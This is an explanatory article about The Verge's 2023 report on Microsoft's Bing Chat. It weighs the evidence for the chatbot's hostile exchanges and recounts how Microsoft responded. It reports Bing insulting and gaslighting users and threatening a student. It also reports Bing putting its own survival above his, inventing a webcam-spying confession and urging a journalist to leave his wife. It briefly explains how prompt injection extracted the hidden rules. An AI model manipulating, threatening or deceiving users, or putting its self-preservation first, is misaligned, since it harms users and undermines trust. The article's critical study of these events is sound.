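# The Verge's 2023 article calling Microsoft's Bing "an emotionally manipulative liar"

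## Bing Chat before the article appeared

James Vincent's news article *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) appeared on the technology site The Verge on 15 February 2023. Vincent collected conversations in which the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine insulted people, insisted on false statements and claimed to have spied on its own developers through their webcams. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) repeated the webcam story the next day. The episode was still remembered for manipulation in November 2024, when the software developer Simon Willison and the journalist Benj Edwards looked back on it under the title "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI" (Willison, *Notes from Bing Chat*, 2024).

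### The launch

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI, in which it had invested billions of dollars, released the chatbot ChatGPT. Google led the search market by a wide margin. Bass (2023), covering the announcement for Bloomberg, called Microsoft's search and browsing services "little-used" and described the new Bing as a bid to gain ground by being first with conversational answers. Warren reported in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*, a history of the product published in The Verge on 23 February, that the company had planned its event for late February but moved it forward by a couple of weeks to counter Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT. Warren relied on unnamed sources, so this account of the motive is plausible but unconfirmed.

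In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) said that people make ten billion searches a day and estimated that half go unanswered, because people use search engines for things they weren't designed to do. Bing Chat, the chatbot in the new Bing, was meant to handle longer questions, such as how to plan a trip or which television to buy. Users could ask follow-up questions, check the answers against linked web pages, and have the chatbot write emails or make a quiz.

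Few people could use Bing Chat at first. Microsoft opened a limited preview on desktop computers, where anyone could try sample queries and join a waiting list, and it planned to let in millions over the following weeks. Willison (2023) wrote in *Bing*, a blog post from the same day as the article, that people on the list had begun to get access that week. So the conversations in the article come from a product about a week old, used by people from the waiting list who were probably keener than the average searcher to test its limits.

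Microsoft described the model behind the chatbot only as a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customized for search. Many people guessed correctly that it was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. On the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 in March, GeekWire reported Microsoft's confirmation that preview users had been using an early version of it for five weeks.

### How Bing Chat produced a reply

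Bing Chat was built on a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that writes by making such predictions one after another. When it writes a reply, the model can use only what it learned in training and its context, which is all the text it receives, including the conversation so far.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document from April 2023 on the company's approach to responsible AI, sets out what went into that context. Together with Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, a blog post from February by Jordi Ribas, the company's head of search and AI, it gives roughly this sequence:

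1. The user types a message. Microsoft's example is someone planning an anniversary trip who wants ideas within a three-hour flight of London.
2. A component called Bing Orchestrator works out a set of search queries from the message and the conversation, and fetches results from Bing's index.
3. Microsoft's software sends the language model four things together: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and the metaprompt. "Metaprompt" is Microsoft's word for the hidden instructions that guide the chatbot. The company's sample line is "communicate in the user's language of choice."
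4. The model writes a reply. Bing displays it with links to the web pages it drew on, and with buttons that suggest what the user might type next.

Separate programs, which Microsoft calls classifiers, check messages and replies for harmful content. When one flags something, Bing can withhold the reply or steer the user to another topic. The April document came out two months after the article, and Microsoft was changing the product daily during the preview, so the details may not match what was running in mid-February. But Ribas's post, written within about two weeks of the launch, describes the same basic arrangement.

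Edwards (2023), in *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack*, a report for Ars Technica, explained that the model treats the whole conversation as a single document, a transcript that it tries to continue. Microsoft's instructions come first, followed by the user's remarks and the chatbot's own earlier replies. Each new reply extends the transcript, so if the conversation has turned into an argument, the model has an argument to continue.

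Microsoft used the search results to keep the replies accurate, a method it calls grounding. The model was supposed to base its answers on text from the web rather than on what it had learned in training, but it did not always do so. Willison relayed Dmitri Brereton's finding that even Microsoft's launch demonstration included made-up figures in a comparison of two clothing companies. The comparison gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, when the true number was $2.00. By April Microsoft had conceded that the chatbot could add information that none of its sources contained, and that this might happen more often with financial data and the precise dates of events.

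The metaprompt shapes replies by changing what the model reads. Developers can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or ratings. The best-known kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give replies that people rate highly. OpenAI had used it on ChatGPT. According to Willison, human trainers held vast numbers of conversations with the bot and selected the best responses. A fine-tuned habit stays with the model whatever the context, whereas the effect of a line in the metaprompt depends on the other text in the context. Microsoft's launch post did not explain how the company had customized its model, and people soon began to guess.

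### The hidden rules

The metaprompt stayed hidden for about a day. On 8 February, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got Bing Chat to print it using prompt injection, which is text that leads a model to follow instructions from a user or a web page instead of its operator's. Willison had coined the term the previous September. The technique works because the model receives the operator's rules and the user's message as parts of the same document, and a well-chosen message can override the rules.

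A language model can invent a plausible list of rules as easily as it can copy a real one, so a printed list proves little by itself. On 9 February another student, Marvin von Hagen, removed most of the doubt by obtaining the same list through a different prompt injection, since invented lists would be unlikely to match so closely. Willison noted that several other people had produced effectively the same text in other ways. By 10 February Liu's original message had stopped working, but he soon found another that worked. Bing Chat later wrote hostile things about both students.

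On 14 February, Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, told The Verge that the rules were genuine and "part of an evolving list of controls", as Warren reported in *These are Microsoft’s Bing AI secret rules*. Her confirmation covers the list that Liu and von Hagen found. Because the list could change, nobody outside the company could say which version was in force during any later conversation.

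The list Warren published has nearly forty lines. Most are routine rules, such as a limit of three searches per turn, bold type for relevant words, and a ban on copyrighted song lyrics. A few relate directly to the conversations in the article.

Microsoft wanted the replies to be informative, logical, and "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging", and to avoid controversy. Its instructions for the chatbot did not cover what to do when a user says it has made a mistake.

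Almost every line of the list calls the chatbot "Sydney", and one forbids it to disclose that name. The last line tells it to refuse any request to reveal or change its rules, because they are "confidential and permanent". The chatbot often disclosed the name anyway, and users had been posting replies on Reddit in which it introduced itself as Sydney. Roulston explained that this was an internal code name for an earlier chat project, which Microsoft was phasing out. The public kept using the name, and came to apply it to the chatbot's hostile or emotional side.

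The rules also put the end of Sydney's internal knowledge at "some point in the year 2021" and rely on web searches for the rest. Training alone cannot provide such a model with today's date or show whether a film due in December 2022 has come out. The model has to get this information from its context and give it more weight than its older training data.

Finally, the list limits Sydney's actions to the chat box. A related line tells it not to suggest tasks that it "cannot perform", such as booking a flight or sending an email. These instructions could not enforce the limits by themselves, but they match Microsoft's account of the system, in which the model takes in text, relies on Bing for searches and puts out text. Neither the rules nor that account includes a way to operate a webcam.

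### The tests before launch and the complaint of November 2022

Sydney was older than the new Bing. According to Warren's history, Microsoft began building simple search chatbots in 2017, using much weaker technology than OpenAI's. It later replaced separate bots for individual websites with a single bot, Sydney, for general questions. Microsoft began testing Sydney in India in late 2020 and extended the tests to a small number of countries during 2021. It labelled the feature experimental, and hardly anyone outside the company noticed it.

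In the summer of 2022, OpenAI shared its new model with Microsoft. Ribas called it "game-changing". According to Microsoft's April document, the company began exploratory work on GPT-4 late that summer and did extensive red teaming with OpenAI, in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful responses from the model before it had safeguards. A second group of experts then ran many rounds of the same kind of testing on the Bing product itself before the preview opened. Warren's unnamed sources told him that early versions of Sydney had "far less personality" until late 2022.

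On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum under the heading "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Mollman (2023) describes the exchange in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, an article for Fortune. Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after it was compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied, "You are either foolish or hopeless. You cannot report me to anyone." It then called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the idea "a futile and desperate attempt" and Gupta "either delusional or paranoid".

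The thread went unnoticed for almost three months. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, pointed it out on 20 February 2023, after the article and several others had made Bing Chat notorious. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, then put it at the end of a timeline of Microsoft's promises about responsible AI in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* He said he had at first suspected a hoax, but that it was not one.

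He was probably right, although Mollman could not independently confirm the replies and Microsoft did not comment when Fortune asked about them. The best argument that the replies are real is that they were posted in November, before there were any reports like February's for a hoaxer to copy. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* remarked on how closely the post resembled those later reports, and Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, saw the same arguing and gaslighting in it as in the newer conversations. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

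It is harder to establish what Microsoft knew. The complaint was on the company's own website for eleven weeks before the launch, and at least one person working for the company read it. Matsakis (2023) quotes the customer service representative's reply in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, a Semafor article: "I'm not quite sure I understand your post. Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Another user had written in the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. None of this shows that the warning reached anyone with a say in the launch, and the representative's confusion suggests that it went no further.

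Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted on 19 February, the day before Schmidt's post, that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the analysis behind this claim seemed to have overlooked a few complaints. He did not say that Microsoft had seen the problem and launched anyway. One thread cannot show how common such replies were, because Microsoft has not published how many people used the test version or how many of them complained.

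It is also unclear which model wrote Gupta's replies, and Microsoft did not say. Roulston described the Indian tests as a chat feature "based on earlier models". If that description covers November 2022, the hostility began before Bing used GPT-4, so GPT-4 cannot be the whole cause. Warren, however, places the rude replies in the months when Microsoft was already testing the new model, and his sources date the change in personality to the same period.

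Gupta's complaint weakens one defence of Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, said the chatbot's stranger conversations "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had also put the chatbot in front of ordinary users in a test market, which is the usual way to find problems that a lab misses, and Gupta, one of those users, had reported this one. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for not reading a few forum posts, but she was less forgiving about their surprise, since Microsoft had a similar experience in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that it took offline in less than 24 hours after it began posting racist messages.

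## What the article reported and how well each exchange is attested

A week after the launch, people with access to Bing Chat were posting conversations much like Gupta's on Reddit and Twitter. Vincent based the article on these posts and on his Verge colleagues' own conversations with the chatbot. He warned readers that nobody could confirm all of them, because a chatbot gives different replies to the same question and Microsoft seemed to be changing the product continually. He still thought many were real because there were a lot of reports, some came from AI and technology experts he trusted, some people had recorded their screens, and Verge staff had received similar replies.

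That is a reasonable case for the collection as a whole, but it doesn't establish that any single exchange is authentic, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### The argument about the year

The best-known exchange began on 12 February, when a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing Chat where *Avatar* was showing that day. Bing Chat took this to mean the original 2009 film, so the user gave the sequel's full title, *Avatar: The Way of Water*. Bing Chat replied that the film was "not yet released" and would open on 16 December 2022, though it had already been in cinemas for eight weeks. Willison copied out long stretches of the exchange.

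The user asked for the date, and Bing Chat correctly gave it as 12 February 2023. According to PhilSTAR Life, it also claimed that this date fell before the film's release on 16 December 2022. When the user pointed out that 2022 can't be in the future if it is already 2023, Bing Chat agreed and apologised. But instead of correcting its claim about the film, it changed the year to 2022, which left about ten months to wait.

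The user kept objecting and the replies became more hostile. The user's phone showed 2023, but Bing Chat suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. When the user said that Bing was mistaken because it was new, Bing Chat answered that it had been around since 2009, which is true of the search engine but not the chatbot. It complained that the user was wasting its time. When the user asked why it sounded aggressive, it said it was being assertive and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn".

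By this point the user was trying to make peace and said their intentions had been good all along. Bing Chat replied that the user had been "wrong, confused, and rude", and said of itself, "I have been a good Bing." Its final message offered three choices: admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing and ask about something else, or end the conversation and start a new one "with a better attitude". Below the message, where Bing normally suggested follow-up questions, were buttons for apologising and for changing the subject.

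In the messages Willison quotes, the user neither abuses Bing Chat nor asks it to play a role. The user wanted to see a film and then disagreed with Bing Chat about what year it was. In several of the other exchanges, users asked questions that invited an emotional or dramatic answer, so this exchange is better evidence that an ordinary search could go wrong.

The evidence that this exchange happened is weaker. It comes from screenshots posted by a pseudonymous Reddit user, Curious_Evolver, which became widely known after Jon Uleis tweeted about them on 13 February, as Fortune (2023) reported the next day. The Washington Post said in a story reprinted by The Day as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* that it could not independently verify the screenshots it described, including these. Willison admitted that the conversation looked like a prank but was fairly sure it wasn't,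 partly because Curious_Evolver's earlier comments looked like those of an ordinary Reddit user, and partly because the replies resembled other examples that were coming out.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who became famous for stopping the WannaCry ransomware attack, supplied better evidence. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* notes that he had seen the Reddit post. He asked Bing Chat about a different film, *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, which had come out in November 2022. Bing Chat again insisted that it was 2022 and told him, "You are the one who is confused or delusional." The same reply contains the words "I'm not gaslighting you", so Hutchins had probably made that accusation first, and he may have pushed harder than Curious_Evolver did. But he had a professional reputation to lose, and he got the same error and tone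 with a new question, which a hoax by one Reddit user would not explain.

### Anger at the students who exposed the rules

Kevin Liu had got Bing Chat to print its hidden rules, and the chatbot told other users, including Verge staff, that he had harmed it and that it should be angry with him. When some users said that publicising prompt injections could help Microsoft make the chatbot more secure, it accused them of lying and wrote, "I think you are planning to attack me too."

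Bing Chat could search the web for coverage of Liu's conversation, though it could not have remembered the conversation itself. Liu's tweet about the rules had over two million views within five days, according to Know Your Meme, and news sites had covered it. A user who asked about the leak would therefore bring pages about Liu into the model's context. Vincent described this as the chatbot "learning about itself", which is fair in the sense that it could read search results about itself without Microsoft retraining the model on its press coverage.

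This is the best attested behaviour in the article, because other people could try it. On 13 February a Reddit user called mirobin reported that Bing Chat became very hostile when asked to look up articles about Liu's prompt injection. Because mirobin had specifically mentioned Ars Technica's coverage, the site ran its own test and published a confirmation on 14 February, the day before the Verge article came out. *Sydney (Microsoft)*, an encyclopedia entry on the chatbot, gives this sequence. Tom Warren wrote in another Verge piece, reposted by Techyes, that in The Verge's own testing "just a couple of prompts" about Bing-related articles could produce a hostile reply. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* reported that Bing Chat went on to attack the Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, as "the culprit and the enemy".

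Marvin von Hagen's exchange does not appear in the article, but it belongs with those that do. Von Hagen was the other student who had obtained the rules. He was a 23-year-old former Tesla intern, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023). He asked Bing Chat what it knew about him, what its honest opinion of him was, and whether it was more important to protect its rules or not to harm him. He published both his question and the reply.

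Bing Chat ran two web searches and correctly identified him as a student in Munich who had tweeted its rules. It then called him curious and intelligent, but also "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him, though it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". It also threatened to report him to the authorities if he hacked it again.

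Von Hagen himself had raised the idea of harming him and asked the chatbot to rank it against its rules. Much of the reply paraphrases those rules, including the ban on writing creative content for influential politicians. The exchange therefore shows that Bing Chat would write a threat when someone offered it the choice, but not that it would threaten a user who had asked about something else. Bing Chat also had no known means of harming anyone outside the chat.

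The evidence that the reply was real is that von Hagen posted it under his own name and that Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, soon got something similar. Thompson had failed to reproduce the viral conversations by typing in the same prompts, but he succeeded when he followed up von Hagen's tweet and asked Bing Chat what it knew about von Hagen. Axios reported that Thompson got it to vow revenge on the student.

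Von Hagen himself seems to have asked more than once. His tweet quotes the phrase "integrity and confidentiality", while Willison's transcript has "integrity and safety", a small difference one would expect between two runs. Another of his screenshots, described by Tangermann in *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, shows Bing Chat's statement that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

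### The lost memory

In the article's shortest exchange, Vincent reported that a user asked Bing Chat how it felt about not remembering past conversations, and that it answered "sad and scared". Willison reproduced the whole conversation, which a Reddit user called yaosio had posted, and the earlier part somewhat changes how that answer reads.

Yaosio began by asking whether Bing Chat could remember their previous session. Bing Chat said that it could and that it stored every conversation with its users. It offered to recall this one, but displayed an empty box. When yaosio pointed out that the box was empty, Bing Chat said it must have lost some of its memories and begged for help. Yaosio asked how this made it feel only after that.

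The reply contains nine sentences that begin "I feel sad because" and ten that begin "I feel scared because". When Yaosio explained that Microsoft had designed it that way, Bing Chat responded with a series of questions, including "Why do I have to be Bing Search?"

The claim about memory was false. Yaosio had started a new session, so the model had nothing to recall, and it had not lost any memories. The rest of the conversation describes a loss that never happened. Nobody can check the model's statements about sadness against a record. Willison thought it crucial to recognise that this was a language model predicting the next words, not an AI having an existential crisis. The question also assumed that Bing Chat had feelings about its memory, so a reply that goes along with the assumption is poor evidence for those feelings.

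No published reproduction of this exchange has turned up. The Washington Post included it among the screenshots it could not verify, and Willison was "reasonably confident" that it was real because it resembled the other examples. It is therefore the least well attested exchange in the article, though there is no particular reason to think yaosio invented it.

### The webcam story

In a conversation with a member of The Verge's staff, Bing Chat claimed it had watched Microsoft's developers through their laptop webcams and seen colleagues complaining about their bosses and flirting. It said it could turn the cameras on and off without anyone noticing and hack the developers' devices and networks, and wrote, "I could do whatever I wanted, and they could not do anything about it."

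Vincent did not quote the question that led to this. Tangermann, in *Bing AI Claims It Spied on Microsoft Employees Through Their Webcams*, reported that the staff member asked for a "juicy story". *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's odd behaviour, describes it as a request for inside gossip about Microsoft. Dazed attributed the story to a "gossipy" version of Bing.

These descriptions agree that someone asked for something scandalous, but the difference between them affects how to judge the reply. If the user asked for a juicy story, fiction may have been fine, and Bing Chat did roughly what it was told. But people who ask for gossip normally want to hear about things that happened, so if that was the request, Bing Chat should have said it had none. In either case, Bing Chat wrote the story in the first person as something it had done, and the passage in the article contains no hint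 that it was made up. Vincent acknowledged later in the article that the user was steering the chatbot towards a certain end, but the opening paragraph, which lists the webcam claim alongside the insults and sulking, doesn't mention this.

No evidence has emerged that the spying took place. Axios wrote that Bing Chat "almost certainly can't do this", which fits Microsoft's account of the system. Vincent called the story a possible source of disinformation, and that worry seems right, since someone who saw the quotation without the request that prompted it could easily take it for a confession.

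The conversation itself is well attested because The Verge was reporting what its own employee had seen, and there may also be a recording. On 15 February Nathan Edwards, the site's reviews editor, tweeted that Bing Chat had confessed to spying on one of its developers, falling in love with that developer, and then committing murder. He said he had started recording his screen because Bing's safety check had removed an earlier answer. Edwards may well be the unnamed staff member in the article, since the site, date and subject all match, but this is a guess. Warren also tweeted that day about Bing Chat falling in love with a developer and watching employees' webcams, and the Daily Maverick reproduced his post.

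### Whether the screenshots were real, and how typical they were

Many readers doubted the reported exchanges. In a forum thread titled *Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar*, one member argued that if Bing behaved like this, somebody would have kept trying until they had it on video. Such recordings existed. Vincent mentioned screen recordings, and Nathan Edwards had made one. The philosopher Seth Lazar posted another, with the caption "Watch as Sydney/Bing threatens me then deletes its message", which is preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users*. The message included the words "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Recordings are especially useful here because Bing could delete a reply after displaying it, leaving the user nothing to photograph.

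Reporters also had trouble in their own sessions. Samantha Murphy Kelly of CNN said that Bing Chat called her "rude and disrespectful". According to Fortune, The Washington Post reported that Bing Chat claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" on learning that its questioner was a journalist. In one set of tests, Jacob Roach of Digital Trends saw nothing quite like the posts on Reddit, although Bing Chat did end up arguing. In another session, it told him that it was perfect and made no mistakes, then insisted that his name was Bing.

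Together, this evidence makes it very hard to believe that the hostility was a hoax. Any particular screenshot might still be fake, and Willison's argument from resemblance gets weaker as a style becomes famous, since a forger can copy it. Only the exchanges with Hutchins, Ars Technica, The Verge's staff and the other named people who published what they had seen rest on more than resemblance.

The screenshots don't show how often Bing Chat turned hostile, because people post conversations that are strange, not ordinary ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that Bing Chat held 100,000 conversations in a week and turned hostile in one out of every thousand. That would produce a hundred hostile transcripts, enough to fill a Reddit page and several news articles, while the other 99,900 conversations left no public trace. The same hundred transcripts could come from a chatbot that turned hostile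 in half of its conversations, if most users didn't post them. Vice found the Bing page on Reddit "full of many examples", which we would expect in either case.

Thompson's failures and Roach's milder results suggest that repeating someone else's words did not easily reproduce the worst replies. This is also weak evidence, because replies vary from run to run and Microsoft was removing triggers as it learned of them. The rate of such replies also depended on the subject. If Warren's experience was typical, a user who asked about articles on Bing needed only a couple of prompts to get one, but we can infer very little from that about users who asked about holidays. Estimating an overall rate would have required a random sample of conversations, which only Microsoft could have drawn.

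When The Verge asked Bing Chat about being called "unhinged", the chatbot replied that the conversations were "isolated incidents". It had no access to a count of its conversations, so its reply is not evidence of how common such exchanges were, even if it was correct.

### "Liar", and "people love it"

The headline is stronger than the article. "Liar" and "manipulative" suggest someone who knows the truth and wants to mislead, and Vincent's opening paragraph similarly describes Bing as lying, sulking and gaslighting. Later he warned that it is "extremely easy to get carried away" with the fiction of a chatbot going rogue, and pointed out that such systems follow their users' cues and the stories in their training text. He also printed a statement from Microsoft's Caitlin Roulston, who said that an early preview could give unexpected answers for reasons such as the length of the conversation.

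The exchanges support the milder version, since they show Bing Chat writing false things with great confidence and pressuring people who disagreed. The closest it came to lying was in the *Avatar* conversation, where it gave the right year and shortly afterward denied it. But in the same conversation it also placed February 2023 before December 2022, which looks more like confusion than a plan to deceive.

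The headline's other claim, that people love Bing, has less evidence behind it. Vincent wrote that "a quick scan of social media" showed many people liking the glitches, and quoted two of them, a Twitter user who loved how unhinged Bing was and a Reddit user who found it hilarious. Plenty of others did enjoy it. Willison had been laughing at the examples all day, though he thought the product was a badly inappropriate use of AI. But people who post about a chatbot for fun aren't a fair sample of its users, just as hostile transcripts aren't a fair sample of its conversations. Most of the people laughing were also not the ones Bing Chat had insulted.

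TheWrap's *The Wacky, Unhinged Bing Chatbot Is Still Good for Microsoft’s Business* gave some harder evidence of interest, reporting that Bing's app had almost overtaken Google's in downloads "last Saturday". It also reported that a Microsoft employee considered it a win that people were writing about Bing at all. That Saturday was probably 11 February, the day before Curious_Evolver asked about *Avatar*. If so, people were downloading the app for the chatbot Microsoft had advertised and had not yet heard about the exchanges The Verge reported.

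## How Microsoft, commentators and safety researchers responded

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* on the night of 15 February, the day the article appeared. The unsigned blog post covered slow loading and sports scores as well as the chatbot's behaviour, but didn't mention the article or any particular conversation. Microsoft reported that 71% of users gave the new answers a thumbs up.

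Microsoft did not say how many people had rated answers. A thumbs up shows only that someone liked an answer, which may still be wrong. The people who prepared the launch demonstration had missed the made-up earnings figures in it.

Microsoft said the strange replies occurred in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" and gave two causes. Very long conversations can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes adopts the user's tone. Microsoft said the tone problem took "a lot of prompting", so most users would never see it.

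The *Avatar* exchange fits neither cause very well, though both are plausible because each new reply continues everything already in the context. Willison's transcript has twelve messages from the user, and Fortune quoted a further reply that suggests a thirteenth. The full exchange may have been a little longer, since Willison was copying out highlights. But Bing Chat was wrong about the film from the user's second message, and in reply to the eighth it wrote that the user was wasting its time.

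The user's tone doesn't explain the insults either. Some of the messages were blunt ("you are wrong trust me on this one"), but none was abusive, and Bing Chat had written "trust me" first. A model matching its user's tone should have calmed down when the user said their intentions were good, but Bing Chat replied that the user had shown it only bad intentions.

Warren noted in *Microsoft says talking to Bing for too long…* that Bing had turned hostile toward The Verge's staff after only a couple of prompts about coverage of Bing. Warren also noted that Microsoft was considering a tool for starting a new conversation, even though there was already a big "new topic" button beside the text box.

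*Is Bing too belligerent?* (2023), an Associated Press report reprinted by Arab News, says Bing Chat became defensive after a handful of questions about its past mistakes. As the conversation went on, it compared the reporter, Matt O'Brien, to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. In the radio report that WFAE (2023) carried, Bing Chat became belligerent only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut it down. Long conversations probably made such replies worse, but Bing Chat could also turn hostile in short ones. Criticism of Bing seems to have been a separate trigger, which Microsoft's post did not mention.

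Microsoft also made more modest claims in the post than it had at the launch. GeekWire recalled that Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, had introduced the product as "the next generation of search and browsing". Eight days later, Microsoft wrote that the product was "not a replacement or substitute for the search engine".

### The limits on conversations

On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and fifty per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Microsoft explained the caps in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model, that most people found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had fifty or more messages.

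*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) had reported a more useful figure from a spokesperson, who said that ninety per cent of conversations had fewer than fifteen messages. About one in ten therefore reached fifteen, which is hardly rare. If Microsoft also counted the chatbot's replies as messages, some of those conversations were only about eight turns long.

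A five-turn cap would have ended the *Avatar* conversation roughly while Bing Chat was still politely insisting that the year was 2022. The user would have missed the remarks about phone viruses and wasted time, but would still have had the wrong answer about the film. The cap also would not have prevented replies that turned hostile after two prompts. Microsoft had another measure for those. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) described how Bing Chat began to answer many questions by saying that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

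No source attributes Microsoft's limits on Bing chats to the article. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) blamed "a flurry of incidents" involving researchers and journalists. Davalos and Bass (2024) also blamed Bing's odd replies in general.

Some users objected to the change. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* described a backlash on social media, and a forum member called chef (2023) shared an Ars Technica report about fans unhappy with a "lobotomized" Bing Chat.

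Microsoft began loosening the limit within days. It allowed six turns from the following Tuesday, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, and announced that it would test a setting for more precise or more creative replies. Digital Trends (2023) reported an increase to ten turns on 8 March. The limit then rose to fifteen, the length at which Microsoft had said problems arose, and to twenty by the end of the month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). By June it was thirty, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

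Microsoft was changing the model during those months, so the return of long conversations doesn't show that their length had been harmless. The rudeness also hadn't gone away completely. On 1 May, OnMSFT's *Bing Chat is still showing its ‘rude personality’ even with restrictions* (2023) relayed a complaint from Reddit.

### Kevin Roose's conversation

The day before Microsoft imposed the limits, The New York Times published a column by its technology writer Kevin Roose about two hours he had spent with Bing Chat on the evening of 14 February. The chatbot called itself Sydney and said it loved him. It told him he did not really love his wife and tried to persuade him to leave her. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then went back to writing, "I just want to love you."

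Roose published the transcript under his own name, so there is much better evidence for this conversation than for those in anonymous screenshots. Microsoft's explanation also fits this conversation best, because it was very long and had turned personal well before the rake came up. In its post of 15 February, Microsoft mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions". This may refer to Roose, whose column came out the next morning, but Microsoft named nobody.

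The *Avatar* exchange was already spreading on Twitter when the article and the column appeared, and it eventually drew over 7.6 million views there, according to Upworthy. Vincent collected scattered cases under a memorable headline. The next day, The Express Tribune based a news story on that headline, *Microsoft Bing is being called an ‘emotionally manipulative liar’* (2023). A Shostack + Friends Blog post that also quoted Roose called Vincent's piece "the kicker" and judged him "both right, and incomplete".

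Roose's column seems to have received wider general news coverage than The Verge's article. Fortune (2023), in an 18 February report on how the companies were trying to reassure the public, introduced his conversation as perhaps the most prominent case, and NPR told his story alongside O'Brien's. When Davalos and Bass recalled the episode in 2024, they wrote of "lengthy, highly personal and odd responses" and the name Sydney, which sounds much more like Roose's conversation than an argument about cinema times. The column probably did more to make the public remember the episode, though the article did more to spread the charge of manipulation.

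### Bing Chat on James Vincent

When asked about Vincent soon afterwards, Bing Chat called him "biased and unfair" and wrote that "he did not respect me or my users". His colleague Robertson reported in *AI search engines are not your friends* that The Verge had seen similar replies about other reporters. Bing Chat probably produced these replies the same way it produced its attacks on Kevin Liu, by running a search that brought critical coverage into its context.

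Adi Robertson found most of this funny, but she objected that a search engine that guilt-trips its critics is a bad product. People learn to use software well by finding out where it fails, and she compared testing Bing Chat to seeing how many lines a spreadsheet can take before it freezes. But most people dislike being unkind and soften their criticism when someone seems hurt. If a program writes as though criticism hurts it, users may hold back even though it can't suffer from their rudeness, and Microsoft then escapes scrutiny it ought to get.

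Robertson also saw a conflict of interest, because the things people look up on a search engine include its own faults. If Bing answered a search for Vincent's reporting with an attack on his fairness, the reader would get a defence of Microsoft's product instead of a search result. She compared this to Google attaching a note reading "this isn't true" to any article that criticised Google.

The comparison is a little unfair, since someone at Google would have to decide to add such a note, while Robertson did not think Microsoft intended these replies. Both would still mislead the reader. In its conversation with the Associated Press, Bing Chat flatly denied the errors that reporters had found. That same week, Microsoft promised to send the model four times as much source data for financial questions.

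### Entertainment, carelessness or misalignment

People who simply enjoyed the episode had a reasonable case, since only testers had access and most of those who laughed knew they were dealing with a program. GeekWire's reporter, who used Bing every day, worried that stories about edge cases, including his outlet's own, were drawing attention away from a real improvement in search.

The attention did Microsoft no obvious harm. OnMSFT's *Bing Chat one month in* (2023) found that Reddit's Bing forum was among the site's top 5% of communities, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported that Bing had reached 100 million daily users, largely because of the chatbot and related features. That total covers the whole search engine, though, so it doesn't show how many people came for the chatbot's outbursts.

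Microsoft wrote that it had not "fully envisioned" people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". In April 2026, NDTV's *Microsoft Chatbot* page reported that the terms of use for Copilot, Bing Chat's successor, said it was for entertainment purposes only. Windows Central's *Artificial Intelligence News* explained the wording as a leftover from when the product was a search companion.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought Microsoft had behaved irresponsibly. His best argument was that ChatGPT, made by Microsoft's partner OpenAI, was far less likely to insult people, so a company could evidently release a better-behaved chatbot at the time. He also said Microsoft had "decided to remove those guardrails", but this was an inference, since nobody had shown that Bing Chat ever had them. He called it "disingenuous" to present the failures as a matter of tone when the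 chatbot could defame people or suggest that users harm others.

Thurrott's *Liar*, a commentary on a site that follows Microsoft closely, also found the decision to launch the chatbot troubling. It pointed out that Mehdi had played prepared videos of the chatbot at the launch event instead of demonstrating it live.

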